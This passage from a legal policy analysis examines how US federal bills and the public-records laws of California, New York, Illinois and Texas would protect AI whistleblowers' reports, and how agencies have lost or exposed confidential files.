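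Section 113 would protect whistleblowers from retaliation, including contractors and former employees, unlike the state acts. A worker could report to a regulator, the Attorney General, a law enforcement agency or a member of Congress, but the section would not require any of them to keep the report or the worker's name confidential. A worker would file a retaliation complaint with the Department of Labor, which would have to notify everyone named in it, including the employer. The section mainly covers reports of violations of federal law on AI, but it would also protect the disclosures listed in a whistleblower statute for federal employees. Those include disclosures of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, so a warning about a dangerous but lawful plan could qualify.

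Senator Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792; House version H.R. 3460) was still a bill in August 2026. It would also protect reports about serious dangers to public safety, even if no law has been broken. It too would prohibit retaliation but would place no duty of confidentiality on the officials who receive a report.

### The part of the draft that became a bill

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23, with the announcement *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill omits the whistleblower protections. None of the nine sections described in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office concerns employees who report their employers.

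The bill keeps the need-to-know rule and the confidential channel through which members of the public can report incidents, and puts a new Under Secretary of Commerce in charge. However, it drops failed safety measures from the definition of an incident, leaving only theft of or tampering with a model, loss of control, actual harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer. An evaluator who reported failed tests could no longer be confident that the need-to-know rule applied.

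Its only FOIA exemption is in section 5(r), which covers the reports that licensed outside assessors write about the largest developers. That clause may be defective because it makes the reports "exempt from disclosure under section 552 of title 5" without citing paragraph (b)(3), a citation Congress has required in new Exemption 3 statutes since 2009. A court might accept the clause anyway, because its meaning is plain and Congress can depart from its own drafting rules. A requester would answer that the June draft included the correct citation in section 102, so its sponsors knew how to write one.

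Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act could indirectly help protect the evaluator. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. The Department of Commerce could then argue that it compiled an employee's warning for law enforcement, as Exemption 7 requires. That could allow it to withhold the hazardous transcripts under Exemption 7(F) and, if it had promised confidentiality, the evaluator's identity under 7(D).

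Section 9 of the bill would also bar states from imposing their own obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois acts as examples of laws the section targets. The state confidentiality clauses might survive, since they bind state agencies and not developers. But if the frameworks and reporting duties around them no longer applied, employees would have fewer state violations to report and more reason to write to the Department of Commerce, where the bill gives an individual's report no FOIA exemption.

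The June draft has another weakness that a future bill might repeat. Its promise of confidentiality is in section 102, which would expire three years after enactment. The centre would still have the documents after that, but the statute would no longer protect them. The need-to-know rule in section 111 would expire on the same day.

### Exempting the whole report or redacting it

California's SB 1047, a broader AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have let the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner publish an employee's complaint, or a summary of it, if publication served the public interest and they first redacted confidential information. A year later, SB 53 categorically exempted employee reports from public records requests and did not include a rule on publishing them.

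A categorical exemption protects the evaluator's identity better than redaction does. An officer who redacts a report may miss a clue that the company would recognise, and the company will have read the page by the time anyone notices the mistake. The exemption also gives an employee a simple answer about whether strangers will be able to obtain the report by request, whereas under a redaction rule a lawyer could only explain how officers and judges usually decide.

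The California Legislature gave a different reason. The state constitution requires any law that restricts access to public records to include findings on the interest it protects and why that interest needs protection. SB 53 has a one-sentence finding that covers incident reports, internal-use assessments and employee reports together, and it mentions only danger to public safety and interference with the response to an incident. This explains why the state would withhold the three pages of hazardous transcripts, but not why it would withhold a table showing that a model failed a test. The finding also leaves out retaliation, which is the best reason for protecting an employee's entire report.

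Journalists and open-government groups commonly object that categorical exemptions hide harmless material along with dangerous material. When an agency refuses a request under one, a judge can check that the document belongs to the exempt class but does not consider whether releasing it would hurt anyone. The objection is especially strong if the report is also evidence about the government. Suppose the Attorney General receives the evaluator's 20 pages in March and does nothing, and in October the model helps someone carry out an attack. The report would show what the office had known, but the exemption would still cover it. California's clause has no exception for official misconduct and no expiry date, and it would apply even if the evaluator had already published the report.

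Supporters of the exemption can reply that the public has other ways to learn about safety tests. Before releasing a new model, a large developer in California must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. The Attorney General can also sue, and the court complaint would normally be public. These safeguards do not help much when an evaluator reports that the published summary is wrong, or when the Attorney General decides not to act.

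Under the FRONTIER Act, the government's copy of an outside assessor's report would be exempt from FOIA, but the developer would have to publish a redacted version within 30 days and explain what kind of material it had removed and why. If a federal or state official thought the developer had removed too much, the Under Secretary would review the redactions and could read the original. This suggests that documents full of test results and trade secrets can be safe to publish in part. The Act is an imperfect model for employee reports because assessors sign their reports and do not need to hide their identities from the company.

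The best rule would probably treat different parts of an employee's report differently. A law could permanently exempt from disclosure any hazardous information and anything that might identify the reporter, since the public gains little from either and a mistake could be disastrous. It could exempt the rest while officials investigate, then require them to publish their own account of the alleged danger within a set time, such as a year after the report arrives. In that account, officials can leave out the test dates and any table that only a few people saw, and they can avoid the evaluator's phrasing, which redaction would leave in place.

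But the public would have to trust the officials' account, and officials who had ignored a warning would be tempted to play it down. The law could reduce that risk by letting a judge compare the account with the original in private.

### What the annual reports can tell the public

California's annual reports partly make up for the secrecy. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report each year on critical safety incidents, and the Attorney General must do the same for covered employees' reports. Both offices must send their reports to the Legislature and the Governor. The act does not require them to post the reports online, but it does not exempt the reports from the Public Records Act, so a journalist could request a copy.

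The Attorney General's annual report has to cover only the employee reports that the office has "reviewed". The act requires the Office of Emergency Services to review the incident reports that developers send, but it does not require the Attorney General to review anything an employee sends. If the Attorney General's office received 40 employee reports and read ten, it could lawfully leave out the other 30, and the public would not learn that officials had ignored them.

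The information must also be anonymised and aggregated, which is difficult when there are only a few reports. If two employees came forward in a year and the Attorney General disclosed only that one report concerned biological weapons, a company might infer that somebody on its biology team had written it. The Attorney General must leave out anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality, so in a year with few reports, the annual report may contain little more than their number.

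Other legislatures require less. The Illinois act, New York's section 1422 and both federal texts require annual reports on incidents but not on employee reports. The first Illinois report is not due until January 1, 2029, two years after the act takes effect. But Illinois and New York let the agency include other information it considers relevant to the safety of advanced models, so officials could publish a count of employee reports without an amendment.

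A few statistics about how the office handled its reports would be more useful than a general description of their contents. Here is an invented example:

> Of the 38 reports received, 31 were reviewed. The median wait for a first review was 47 days. Twelve reports alleged that a developer broke its published framework. One report led to a lawsuit.

These figures would let a legislator ask why seven reports went unread and why the office brought only one case, and they would not identify an employee or a company.

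### A drafter's checklist

- **Who is protected.** Cover reports from any current or former worker, including contractors, and from people who do not give their names. An officer should not have to establish someone's job title before applying the exemption.
- **Warnings as well as incidents.** State that a report qualifies even if no harm has happened and even if the writer turns out to be mistaken.
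- **Every recipient.** List each office that the whistleblower provisions allow people to report to, and check that the exemption and the access limits apply to all of them.
- **Related documents.** Include attachments, interview notes, internal emails about the report and anything else that officials derive from it.
- **A duty of secrecy.** Forbid officials to disclose information that could reasonably be expected to identify the reporter, and set a penalty. Say whether the reporter can consent to disclosure.
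- **Hazardous information.** Protect it in a separate paragraph that does not depend on commercial value or a law enforcement purpose, so that it stays exempt when officials release other parts of the report.
- **FOIA citation.** In a federal law, cite section 552(b)(3) of title 5 in every paragraph that creates an exemption.
- **Expiry.** If the reporting programme has an end date, state that confidentiality continues for reports the government already holds. Say the same about repeal and about a ruling that federal law overrides the rest of the act.
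- **Public account.** Set a date by which officials must publish what they can about the alleged danger, and let a judge check their account against the report.
- **Annual figures.** Require the number of reports received as well as the number reviewed, and require publication online.
- **Findings.** Give a separate reason for protecting identity, hazardous information and trade secrets. A court or a later legislature can then see which parts of the report each reason covers.
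- **Cross-references.** Describe the section as well as numbering it, as in "a report under Section 20 (whistleblower protections)", and check every number again after the last amendment.

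## Answering a state request when no AI clause applies

Suppose the 20-page report in the example was written by an infrastructure engineer rather than a safety evaluator. The engineer, who schedules training runs on the company's computing clusters, finds the test results and other documents in a shared folder and sends them all to the California Attorney General. The engineer is not a covered employee, so California's AI clause does not apply, and an officer who receives a request for the report must use the state's general public records law.

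The engineer can still rely on the state's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) leaves in force. An employer that retaliates may have to reinstate the employee, repay lost wages and pay penalties, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations. But section 1102.5 protects reports of violations, not warnings about dangers that break no law. The six pages of test results qualify because they suggest that the company broke its published framework.

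The officer should check the engineer's duties as well as the job title. This engineer only schedules training runs, but one responsible for securing the servers might be a covered employee.

### Where to find California's exemptions

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 473* (2021) renumbered the whole Public Records Act, effective January 1, 2023, without changing its substance. Older court decisions cite the old section numbers.

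| Rule | Section now | Old section |
|---|---|---|
| Privileges and other confidentiality laws | 7927.705 | 6254(k) |
| Complaints and investigation files | 7923.600 | 6254(f) |
| Personnel, medical and similar files | 7927.700 | 6254(c) |
| Balancing test | 7922.000 | 6255 |
| Duty to release segregable parts | 7922.525(b) | 6253(a) |

### The trade secret privilege

Section 7927.705 exempts records that other laws protect, including those covered by the privileges in the Evidence Code. One of these, section 1060, lets the owner of a trade secret refuse to disclose it and prevent others from disclosing it. In *Amgen Inc. v. The California Correctional Health Care Services* (2020), the California Court of Appeal explained that whoever claims the privilege must prove that the information is valuable because others do not know it and that the owner made reasonable efforts to keep it secret.

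The seven pages on training methods should qualify as trade secrets. The test scores would qualify only if a competitor could profit from knowing them. California has no general exemption for business information that falls short of a trade secret. Section 7927.605 protects "corporate proprietary information", but only if a company gives it to an agency that is working with the company on keeping, opening or expanding a facility in the state. An agency therefore cannot withhold embarrassing scores merely because the company keeps them private.

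Under section 1060 the privilege belongs to the owner, so the officer does not have to ask whose secrecy counts, a question that does arise under Exemption 4. But the owner, or the owner's agent or employee, has to claim the privilege. If the officer withholds the seven pages without contacting the company, a journalist could object that nobody has claimed it. Read literally, the section would let the engineer, as an employee, claim the privilege for the company. The engineer could easily do so with a sentence in the report, although a court might insist on a claim from someone with authority to speak for the company.

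Sending the pages to the Attorney General should not destroy the trade secret. Amgen, a drug company, lost its case because it had emailed planned price increases to about 170 registered recipients, as a state law required. It marked the email "Confidential", but the recipients had no duty to keep the prices private and could use them in negotiations with Amgen. The court contrasted this with a 1996 case in which regulators accidentally gave a manufacturer's emissions data to two environmental groups. The data remained a trade secret because the regulators had a legal duty to protect it and the manufacturer had not agreed to its release. The engineer's report is closer to the 1996 case because the engineer's company did not agree to the disclosure either.

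Section 1060 also has an exception that Exemption 4 lacks. The privilege does not apply if it would "tend to conceal fraud or otherwise work injustice". Senate Bill 53 forbids large developers from making materially false statements about their compliance with their frameworks. If the company publicly claimed to be following its framework and the six pages show otherwise, the journalist could demand the scores even if they were trade secrets. The exception would rarely justify releasing the training methods, because withholding them conceals no wrongdoing.

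### Protecting the engineer's identity

Two other privileges in the Evidence Code become exemptions through section 7927.705. Section 1040 covers official information, which is information that a public employee acquired in confidence on the job and that the government has not made public. Section 1041 covers the identity of a person who confidentially reports a violation of law to an authority responsible for enforcing it. Unless another law forbids disclosure, each privilege applies only if the need for confidentiality outweighs the need for disclosure in the interest of justice, so no officer can promise the engineer that a court will never order the name released.

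Section 1041 would not cover an engineer who warned only about a danger that broke no law. The agency would have to rely on section 1040, which does not require an alleged violation.

Both sections require that the agency received the information in confidence, and the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline can help prove this. *California Labor Code § 1102.7* requires the office and any agency to which it refers a call to keep the caller's identity, the employer's name and the information confidential, but only "during the initial review". A form that promises confidentiality for longer would strengthen the state's position when a request arrives a year later.

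The details that could identify a whistleblower also depend on who wrote the report. If an engineer reported test results from a shared folder, the company might first suspect the people who ran the tests, who had no part in the report, and find the engineer only by checking who opened the folder. An officer should therefore remove file paths, download dates and version numbers as carefully as names. Releasing a table that only four people had officially received could also put those four under suspicion.

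### Complaints to the Attorney General

Section 7923.600 gives the broadest protection. It exempts "records of complaints to, or investigations conducted by" the Attorney General's office, the Office of Emergency Services and police agencies. On its face, this covers all 20 pages without any weighing of competing interests. Other agencies have a narrower exemption for investigatory or security files that they compile for law enforcement, correctional or licensing purposes.

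A journalist could argue that the attachments are ordinary company documents and not part of a complaint. Chadwick, Loy and colleagues (2023), in *California Public Records Act Primer*, explain that putting such documents in an investigation file exempts them only when the prospect of enforcement is "concrete and definite". They then stay exempt permanently, even after the investigation ends. The officer can reply that the engineer attached the documents to prove the complaint, so they are part of it from the day they arrive. That is the better reading, but the officer should still record when the office began to consider enforcement.

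The journalist might also argue that the exemption is meant for criminal matters. The First Amendment Coalition's *Accessing consumer complaint records* suggests that it may not cover an investigation in which the Attorney General assesses civil liability, and a company that breaks its framework faces a civil penalty, not prosecution. However, section 7923.600 lists complaints to the Attorney General without limiting them to crimes.

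The public may still be able to learn what the engineer alleged. Section 7923.615 requires state and local law enforcement agencies to disclose the time and substance of complaints they receive, and the time and nature of their response. They may leave out details whose release would endanger someone's safety or an investigation. The Attorney General could argue that this rule covers only police logs. If the argument failed, a journalist could find out that the office had received a warning about failed safety tests and done nothing. A covered employee's report is exempt from the entire act, including this duty, so the public could learn more about the engineer's report than about the evaluator's.

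The engineer has reason to worry about the same rule. Losing a job is not obviously a danger to "safety", and the company could learn from even a short description of the complaint that someone had reported it. The officer should describe the alleged danger in general terms and leave out the name of the test.

### When California officers must balance the interests

If the engineer sends the pages to a state technology office with no enforcement role, section 7923.600 will probably not apply. The office can then use the balancing test in section 7922.000. It must show that, on the facts of the case, the public interest in withholding a record "clearly outweighs" the interest in releasing it.

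The three pages of hazardous transcripts should meet this test easily. PEER's *California Public Records Act* describes a 2013 case in which a court let a university withhold research records partly because the important information about methods and results was already available. The same reasoning counts against withholding the six pages of test results, because the engineer's evidence suggests that the company's published summary of its tests is wrong.

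Two narrower exemptions may cover particular pages. Section 7927.700 covers personnel and similar files if disclosure would be an unwarranted invasion of privacy, which may justify removing colleagues' names from the emails. Section 7929.205, a state counterpart to the federal protection for critical infrastructure information, covers what someone voluntarily gives the Office of Emergency Services, along with that person's identity. It does not cover a copy held by another agency.

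California officers also have less time than federal ones. They must decide within ten calendar days, or 24 in unusual circumstances, and consulting a company is not a listed reason for an extension. They may release most exempt records voluntarily unless another law forbids it. But under section 7921.505, giving a record to one member of the public generally waives the exemption for everyone, so an official who shows the report to one journalist generally cannot refuse it to another.

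### Can the company sue to block release?

California's records act has no procedure for a company that wants to stop a release. The company must bring a separate lawsuit, called a reverse-CPRA action, and show that some other law prohibits the agency from disclosing the record. For federal agencies, the Trade Secrets Act is such a law. It is unclear whether California's trade secret privilege also prohibits disclosure.

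Amgen had obtained an order blocking its price notice from being released to Reuters, but the Court of Appeal reversed it. The judges doubted that section 1060 could support such a suit, because evidentiary privileges normally apply in proceedings where someone can be made to testify. They did not have to decide, since Amgen had not proved that its prices were still secret. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Amgen Inc. v. California Correctional Health Care Services* (2020), the Chamber urged the California Supreme Court to settle the question, but the court declined to review the case.

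Two years later, in *Waymo LLC v. California Department of Motor Vehicles* (2022), a trial judge in Sacramento County Superior Court granted a preliminary injunction blocking a release based on the same privilege. Waymo had given the department details of how its driverless cars work in order to get a permit, and someone requested the application. The department let Waymo propose redactions, which hid even some of the department's own questions, according to Techwire. When the requester objected, the department told Waymo it would release everything unless a court stopped it.

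The Waymo ruling is weak support for an AI company. The department did not oppose the injunction, and the requester never appeared, which the Daily Journal's *Waymo trade secrets to remain protected, judge rules* (2022) calls a key factor. The judge also noted that there was no evidence of fraud. In a dispute over the engineer's report, a journalist could cite the six pages as evidence.

Both companies knew about the requests because the agencies told them. California's records act has no general requirement that agencies notify whoever submitted a record, so an officer can withhold the training methods and release the scores without telling the company first. An officer who does consult the company should check its proposed redactions independently, because section 7921.005 bars an agency from letting another party control the disclosure of information that the public is entitled to see.

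### New York

Section 87(2)(d) of New York's Public Officers Law exempts trade secrets. It also exempts information that a commercial enterprise submits, or that an agency derives from such information, if disclosure would substantially injure the enterprise's competitive position. In *Encore College Bookstores* (1995), New York's highest court held that the injury depends on how valuable the information is to competitors and what it would cost them to get it another way. In a 2016 case involving Verizon, an intermediate appeals court ruled that a true trade secret is exempt without separate proof of injury.

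The engineer is not a commercial enterprise, so the second part of the exemption fits the report poorly. The seven pages on training methods can still qualify as trade secrets, but the scores probably cannot. The state would have to read the word "derived" unusually broadly to protect them.

A company normally claims the exemption when it files records with a state agency. If someone later requests the records, section 89(5) gives the company ten business days to justify its claim, and the company has the burden of proof. A company that loses its administrative appeal has 15 days to sue. This procedure doesn't work for the engineer's report, because the company didn't file it or claim the exemption. The agency would have to prove the exemption itself, perhaps without evidence from the company.

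New York law protects the hazardous transcripts better. Section 87(2)(f) exempts records that could endanger a person's life or safety if disclosed, and the agency does not need a law enforcement purpose to use this exemption. To withhold the engineer's name, an agency can use the exemption for confidential sources in law enforcement records or, if that does not apply, the one for personal privacy.

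A pending bill, A.1410a, would limit each new exemption to three years and require companies to apply for renewal at least 60 days before it expired. The Assembly passed the bill 97 to 46 in March 2026, according to Citizen Portal's *Assembly limits FOIL exemptions to three‑year periods in bid to increase transparency* (2026). Opponents said that a missed deadline could expose sensitive information and that the work would burden more than 100 agencies.

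The bill has passed the Assembly but still needs the Senate's approval and the governor's signature. It will lapse with the legislative term at the end of 2026 if the Senate has not passed it. Even if enacted, it would do little to make the engineer's copy public, because that copy has no company exemption that could expire. It could eventually make the company's own filings public, and those might contain the same scores.

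### Illinois

Illinois makes business information harder to protect when it comes from an employee. Under section 7(1)(g) of its Freedom of Information Act, which the Illinois General Assembly's *SB2713* reproduces, even a trade secret is exempt only if someone furnished it "under a claim" that it is proprietary, privileged or confidential, and if disclosure would cause competitive harm to the person or business.

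The engineer's lawyer should therefore mark the seven pages as the company's confidential information before sending them. A court might not accept a claim from somebody who does not own the secret, but without any claim, the state might have to release training methods that federal and California law would protect.

Illinois gives whistleblowers more protection. Section 7(1)(d)(iv) covers people who "file complaints with or provide information to" administrative, investigative or law enforcement agencies, and does not require a promise of confidentiality. But it applies only if disclosure would "unavoidably" identify the person, so an officer who can protect the person's identity by redacting the record must do that instead of withholding it. The exemption also depends on the record's connection to enforcement, and a requester could argue that the engineer wrote the report before any enforcement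 began.

The hazardous transcripts could fall under section 7(1)(d)(vi), which concerns danger to life or physical safety, if the report is a law enforcement record. Section 7(1)(v), which covers vulnerability assessments designed to identify or prevent attacks on a community's population or systems, might also apply. A test of whether a model will help make a weapon arguably has that purpose.

### Texas

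Texas has no counterpart to the other three states' frontier AI safety acts, but section 418.178 of its Government Code fits the transcripts better than anything in those acts. It makes government-held information confidential if the information is more than likely to assist in building a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The section applies even if the agency has no law enforcement role and the information has no commercial value. A drafter could use it as a starting point for a model clause on hazardous information.

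The business exemption, Section 552.110, is stricter. It requires "specific factual evidence" that the information is a trade secret or that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm to the person who gave it to the agency. Taken literally, the competitive harm provision would not cover the engineer's report, because the engineer gave it to the agency and has no competitors.

Texas also exposes the engineer to more risk, because the agency may have to tell the company about the request. An agency that wants to withhold records usually has to ask the state Attorney General for a ruling within ten business days. If the records may contain a company's proprietary information, the agency must try to notify that company, even if someone else supplied them. Texas recognises an informer's privilege for people who report violations to the responsible authorities, but the privilege protects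 only their identity and does not apply once the company knows who they are.

Companies in Texas briefly had an easier way to keep information confidential. In 2015 the state's supreme court let Boeing use an exemption for information that would give a competitor or bidder an advantage, even if the advantage was not decisive. The city of McAllen later used the exemption to withhold what it had paid the singer Enrique Iglesias for a concert. *Privatization and Trade Secrets* (2019) points to a bill to close the loophole, and the legislature narrowed the exemption that year.

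### Do states still require competitive harm?

New York, Illinois and Texas still require proof of competitive harm for at least some business information, as federal courts did before *Argus Leader*. That ruling interpreted a federal statute and does not bind state courts applying their own laws. The three legislatures wrote the harm requirement into their statutes, so judges cannot remove it by reinterpreting the word "confidential". PEER's *South Dakota Public Record Laws* describes a looser requirement in that state, which exempts commercial information that would "give advantage to business competitors" and also information whose release would "serve no material public purpose".

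California did not follow the federal change either. Ten months after the U.S. Supreme Court's decision, the court in *Amgen* applied the state's own definition of a trade secret. Courts in the four states do not appear to have replaced their tests with the new federal one. State courts are more likely to follow the U.S. Supreme Court where the legislature copied Exemption 4. Rhode Island's statute does not define "confidential", and the state's supreme court borrowed the older federal tests in 2001, so a company there could ask the courts to adopt the new test.

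The table assumes that the engineer sent the report to the state's Attorney General. Every state has some further protection for a pending investigation.

| Pages | California | New York | Illinois | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer's identity (2) | Exempt as part of a complaint | Exempt as a confidential source, or for privacy | Exempt if tied to enforcement and redaction cannot hide it | Exempt unless the company already knows |
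| Test results (6) | Exempt as part of a complaint, but the office may have to disclose its substance | Mostly open | Mostly open | Mostly open |
| Training methods (7) | Exempt as part of a complaint, and probably as trade secrets | Exempt if the agency proves they are trade secrets | Doubtful without a claim of confidentiality | Exempt if specific evidence shows they are trade secrets |
| Hazardous transcripts (3) | Exempt as part of a complaint | Exempt as a danger to life or safety | Probably exempt as a danger to safety or a vulnerability assessment | Confidential if likely to help build a listed weapon |
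| Emails naming colleagues (2) | Exempt as part of a complaint | Names exempt for privacy | Names probably exempt for privacy | Names harder to withhold unless they point to the engineer |

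## Storing reports so that they are not stolen or leaked

An exemption lets an officer refuse a journalist's request for the evaluator's 20 pages, but it does not prevent someone from stealing them or an employee from attaching them to an email by mistake. Agencies have not been taking AI whistleblower reports long enough to have much of a security record, so the best guide is what has happened to other confidential files held by government, including some whistleblowers' complaints.

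### Break-ins, a mistake and a disputed case

Hackers spent years inside the federal courts' records system and stole documents that judges had sealed, according to Bloomberg News' *Russian Hackers Lurked in US Courts for Years, Took Sealed Files* (2025). They used stolen login details and a weakness in an outdated server to get in, and searched specifically for sealed records. Investigators found evidence that the hackers worked for the Russian state. The judiciary publicly confirmed only part of this account. In its August 7 statement, *Cybersecurity Measures Strengthened in Light of Attacks on Judiciary's Case Management System* (2025), it acknowledged "sophisticated and persistent" attacks but did not say what the attackers took.

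The theft matters because agencies rely on sealed filings to protect their sources. An agency that goes to court to defend its redactions may have to explain to the judge, under seal, that only four people had seen a particular table. A thief could learn more about the evaluator from that explanation than from the report. The courts were also slow to improve their defences. They found an earlier major breach in 2020 but did not say until May 2025 that they had begun adding a second identity check at login.

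In January 2024 an intruder broke into a system at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps other federal agencies protect their computers. The system held chemical plants' security plans and assessments of their weak points. CISA (2024) told the plants that the intruder had installed a program on a remote-access device and returned to it several times over two days. Its investigators found no sign that the intruder had gone beyond the device or copied any data. CISA had encrypted the files and kept the keys out of the intruder's reach.

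That was a good outcome, but the agency's letter went out almost five months after the break-in. CISA had never collected addresses for the workers and visitors whose names the plants had submitted for terrorism checks, so it asked the plants to warn them. An agency that lost an anonymous AI report could hardly ask the employer to warn the person who wrote it.

The Food and Drug Administration lost control of whistleblowers' files without anyone breaking into its systems. Scientists there had complained to Congress and others that managers were approving unsafe medical devices. In 2010, after confidential documents reached the press, the agency began monitoring the scientists' computers. According to the House Oversight and Senate Judiciary Committees' *Limitless Surveillance at the FDA* (2014), the software took a screenshot every five seconds. It captured draft complaints with notes in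 the margins, as well as messages to Congress, personal lawyers and the Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal whistleblowers' complaints.

In May 2012 the FDA wanted these records as PDFs and on paper. It sent the job through another office in its department to a contractor, which put about 80,000 pages on a public website, where anyone could search them for six days. The contractor said it had followed instructions, while the department said it had warned the contractor that the material was sensitive. The committees doubted the department's version, because the FDA had not marked the files confidential and the order form listed them as containing no personal or sensitive information. Staff did not prepare the form until the job was finished. The form also had no box for confidential business information, which an AI report would need.

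An alleged data breach at the National Labor Relations Board, which handles workers' complaints against employers, is still in dispute. In April 2025 an IT employee, Dan Berulis, told Congress that members of the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) had arrived in March and unlawfully entered the board's case systems, and that foreign actors might have taken data. A board spokesperson denied that the board had given DOGE access and said an internal investigation had found no breach, according to MPR News' *A whistleblower’s disclosure details how DOGE may have taken sensitive labor data* (2025).

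A federal audit has not settled the matter. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, examined the period from April 16 to July 25, 2025, when two DOGE staff were on loan to the board. Its report, *National Labor Relations Board Detailees Did Not Access IT Systems* (2026), found that they never signed in or collected their laptops. GAO left out March to avoid overlapping with an investigation by the board's inspector general. That investigation was still open in July 2026, according to Wired's *Federal Investigators Say Certain DOGE Records Were Deleted* (2026).

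The auditors also could not verify how much the two staff could have seen, because the board had deleted their system accounts. Wired goes too far in concluding that this left no way to confirm what the board had told the auditors, since the GAO had checked the sign-in logs for the network accounts the two would have needed to reach anything else. But more than a year after the complaint, the public still had no independent finding about March.

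### How secure are California's two offices?

Under California's AI act, covered employees can take their reports to the Attorney General, whose Department of Justice has accidentally exposed confidential data before. On June 27, 2022, the department put interactive charts of firearms statistics online. It meant to show only anonymised totals, but visitors could download the underlying records, including details of people who had applied to carry concealed weapons. The exposure affected about 192,000 people, according to Government Technology.

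The department hired outside lawyers to investigate. Cohen, Michael and Wong (2022), in *Report of Investigative Findings and Recommendations*, found no bad intent. An analyst had loaded more personal data than the charts needed, against the department's rules, and for four months reviewers commented on how the charts looked without asking what data was behind them. On the evening of publication, a stranger warned the Attorney General on Twitter. The analyst insisted that nobody could reach the data. Meanwhile, the server crashed because visitors trying to download the records had filled its storage, and the staff who repaired it did not connect the crash to the exposed data. A division chief then had the charts put back online overnight with the same records behind them.

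The same department will prepare the annual summary of employees' AI reports. Its safest approach would be to work from a separate list that has never contained names or attachments, so that a software mistake would expose little. Before anything goes online, someone who did not build it should also try to get at the underlying data.

Recent audits are not reassuring about either office. The California State Auditor has treated the state's information security as a high risk since 2013. Bodies under the Governor's direct authority, which include the Office of Emergency Services, averaged 1.6 out of 4 for security in July 2025, below the state's minimum of 2. The Attorney General holds a separate constitutional office and does not have to follow the same security policies. Among the bodies exempt from those policies, 46% had failed to meet a requirement to certify their security or plan how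 to fix problems. These figures cover whole groups, so either office could be much better or much worse.

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) has published little that would help an employee judge how securely it stores reports. Its *2025 Leadership Accountability Report* (2025) lists one risk to the organisation, the loss of experienced staff who leave or retire. The report doesn't list computer security, but that does not mean the office neglects it. A legislature could ask for more, such as an independent test of the system that holds AI reports. The office could publish the date of the test and whether it had fixed any faults, without describing them.

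### What a thief could gain from an AI report

The seven pages on training methods describe what worked, so a rival or a foreign state that read them could skip many of the failed experiments that developers spend heavily on. A foreign government could also use the computing figures to judge how far ahead the company is. These details lose value as the rest of the field catches up, so a report needs its strongest protection when it is new, which is also when the most officials want to read it.

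Some reports would be more useful to a thief than the evaluator's. For example, an employee's warning that a company guards its models badly may explain how to steal one.

The three pages of hazardous transcripts pose a different problem, because nobody can make them safe again after a leak. After the break-in to its chemical security system, CISA could tell people to change their passwords, and a plant worried that its security plan had been stolen could revise it. But instructions for making a pathogen would still work after the leak was discovered. The AI company can repair the safeguard that failed, but that only stops its model from giving the same answer again. A court can order a requester to return the pages, but that doesn't remove copies other people already have.

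AI agents can also reduce the time a skilled hacker must spend on a break-in. A small state office with a handful of reports might once have been safe because breaking in was not worth weeks of a hacker's effort, but an agency should no longer count on being too small to attack.

### Asking for less, through a safer channel

The surest way for an agency to keep information from being stolen or leaked is never to receive it. The states' forms for AI incidents already ask for little. New York's form asks for four brief items, and the California act, in Counsel Stack's copy, requires only the same four. The Illinois General Assembly chose them too.

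A reporting form for employees could work in two steps. The evaluator would first describe the test results and list any other documents, and an investigator would then ask for particular ones. In the invented case, the investigator would probably want the six pages of results straight away and the transcripts only when an expert was ready to read them. The investigator might never need the training methods, since the alleged breach of the framework does not depend on them. But the company may dismiss the evaluator or block access to the folder before the investigator asks. An employee who expects that has good reason to send the evidence at once, and the form should allow it.

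To ask the evaluator questions later, staff need a two-way channel that works even when the evaluator is anonymous. The EU's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, has had one since November 2025. The European Commission says the office's whistleblower tool encrypts reports, accepts them in any official EU language, and lets staff send updates and questions to people who report anonymously. The tool takes reports of suspected breaches of the AI Act, so it would help the evaluator only if that law covers what the company did.

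Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the page for California's online portal, invites developers and members of the public to submit reports "confidentially", but it does not mention anonymity or a way to receive replies. It lists safety incidents and companies' internal-use assessments. It does not list covered employees' reports because, as the Institute for Law & AI explains, those go to the Attorney General or a federal authority. An evaluator who used the portal by mistake to report failed tests might lose both the act's protection against retaliation and its exemption from the records law. A sentence on the page directing employees to the right office would prevent that.

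Newsrooms have long taken documents from anonymous sources. Many use SecureDrop, free software from the nonprofit Freedom of the Press Foundation. It gives each source a code phrase for collecting replies, and staff open the documents on a computer that never goes online. An agency could copy this arrangement.

A newsroom can still expose a source while checking a story. In 2017 The Intercept, a news website, showed the US government a copy of a secret report about Russian hacking. According to an FBI affidavit, creases in the copy suggested that someone had printed it. Six people had printed the report, and one of them, Reality Winner, had emailed the outlet from a work computer. An AI company could search its own logs the same way in minutes. A journalist or official who needs the company's comment should, where possible, describe a document rather than share a copy, which may contain clues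 to the source that they cannot see.

Nonprofits can sometimes advise an employee without holding any documents. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, for example, has run a service that puts employees' questions to outside experts without requiring confidential information, which leaves little to steal. If a nonprofit or newsroom does keep the 20 pages, no state auditor will check its computers, so the evaluator has to rely on the organization's reputation.

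Even the best reporting channel does not protect someone who writes the report on a work computer. The FDA's software captured the scientists' complaints while they were still drafting them.

### Keeping the report inside the agency

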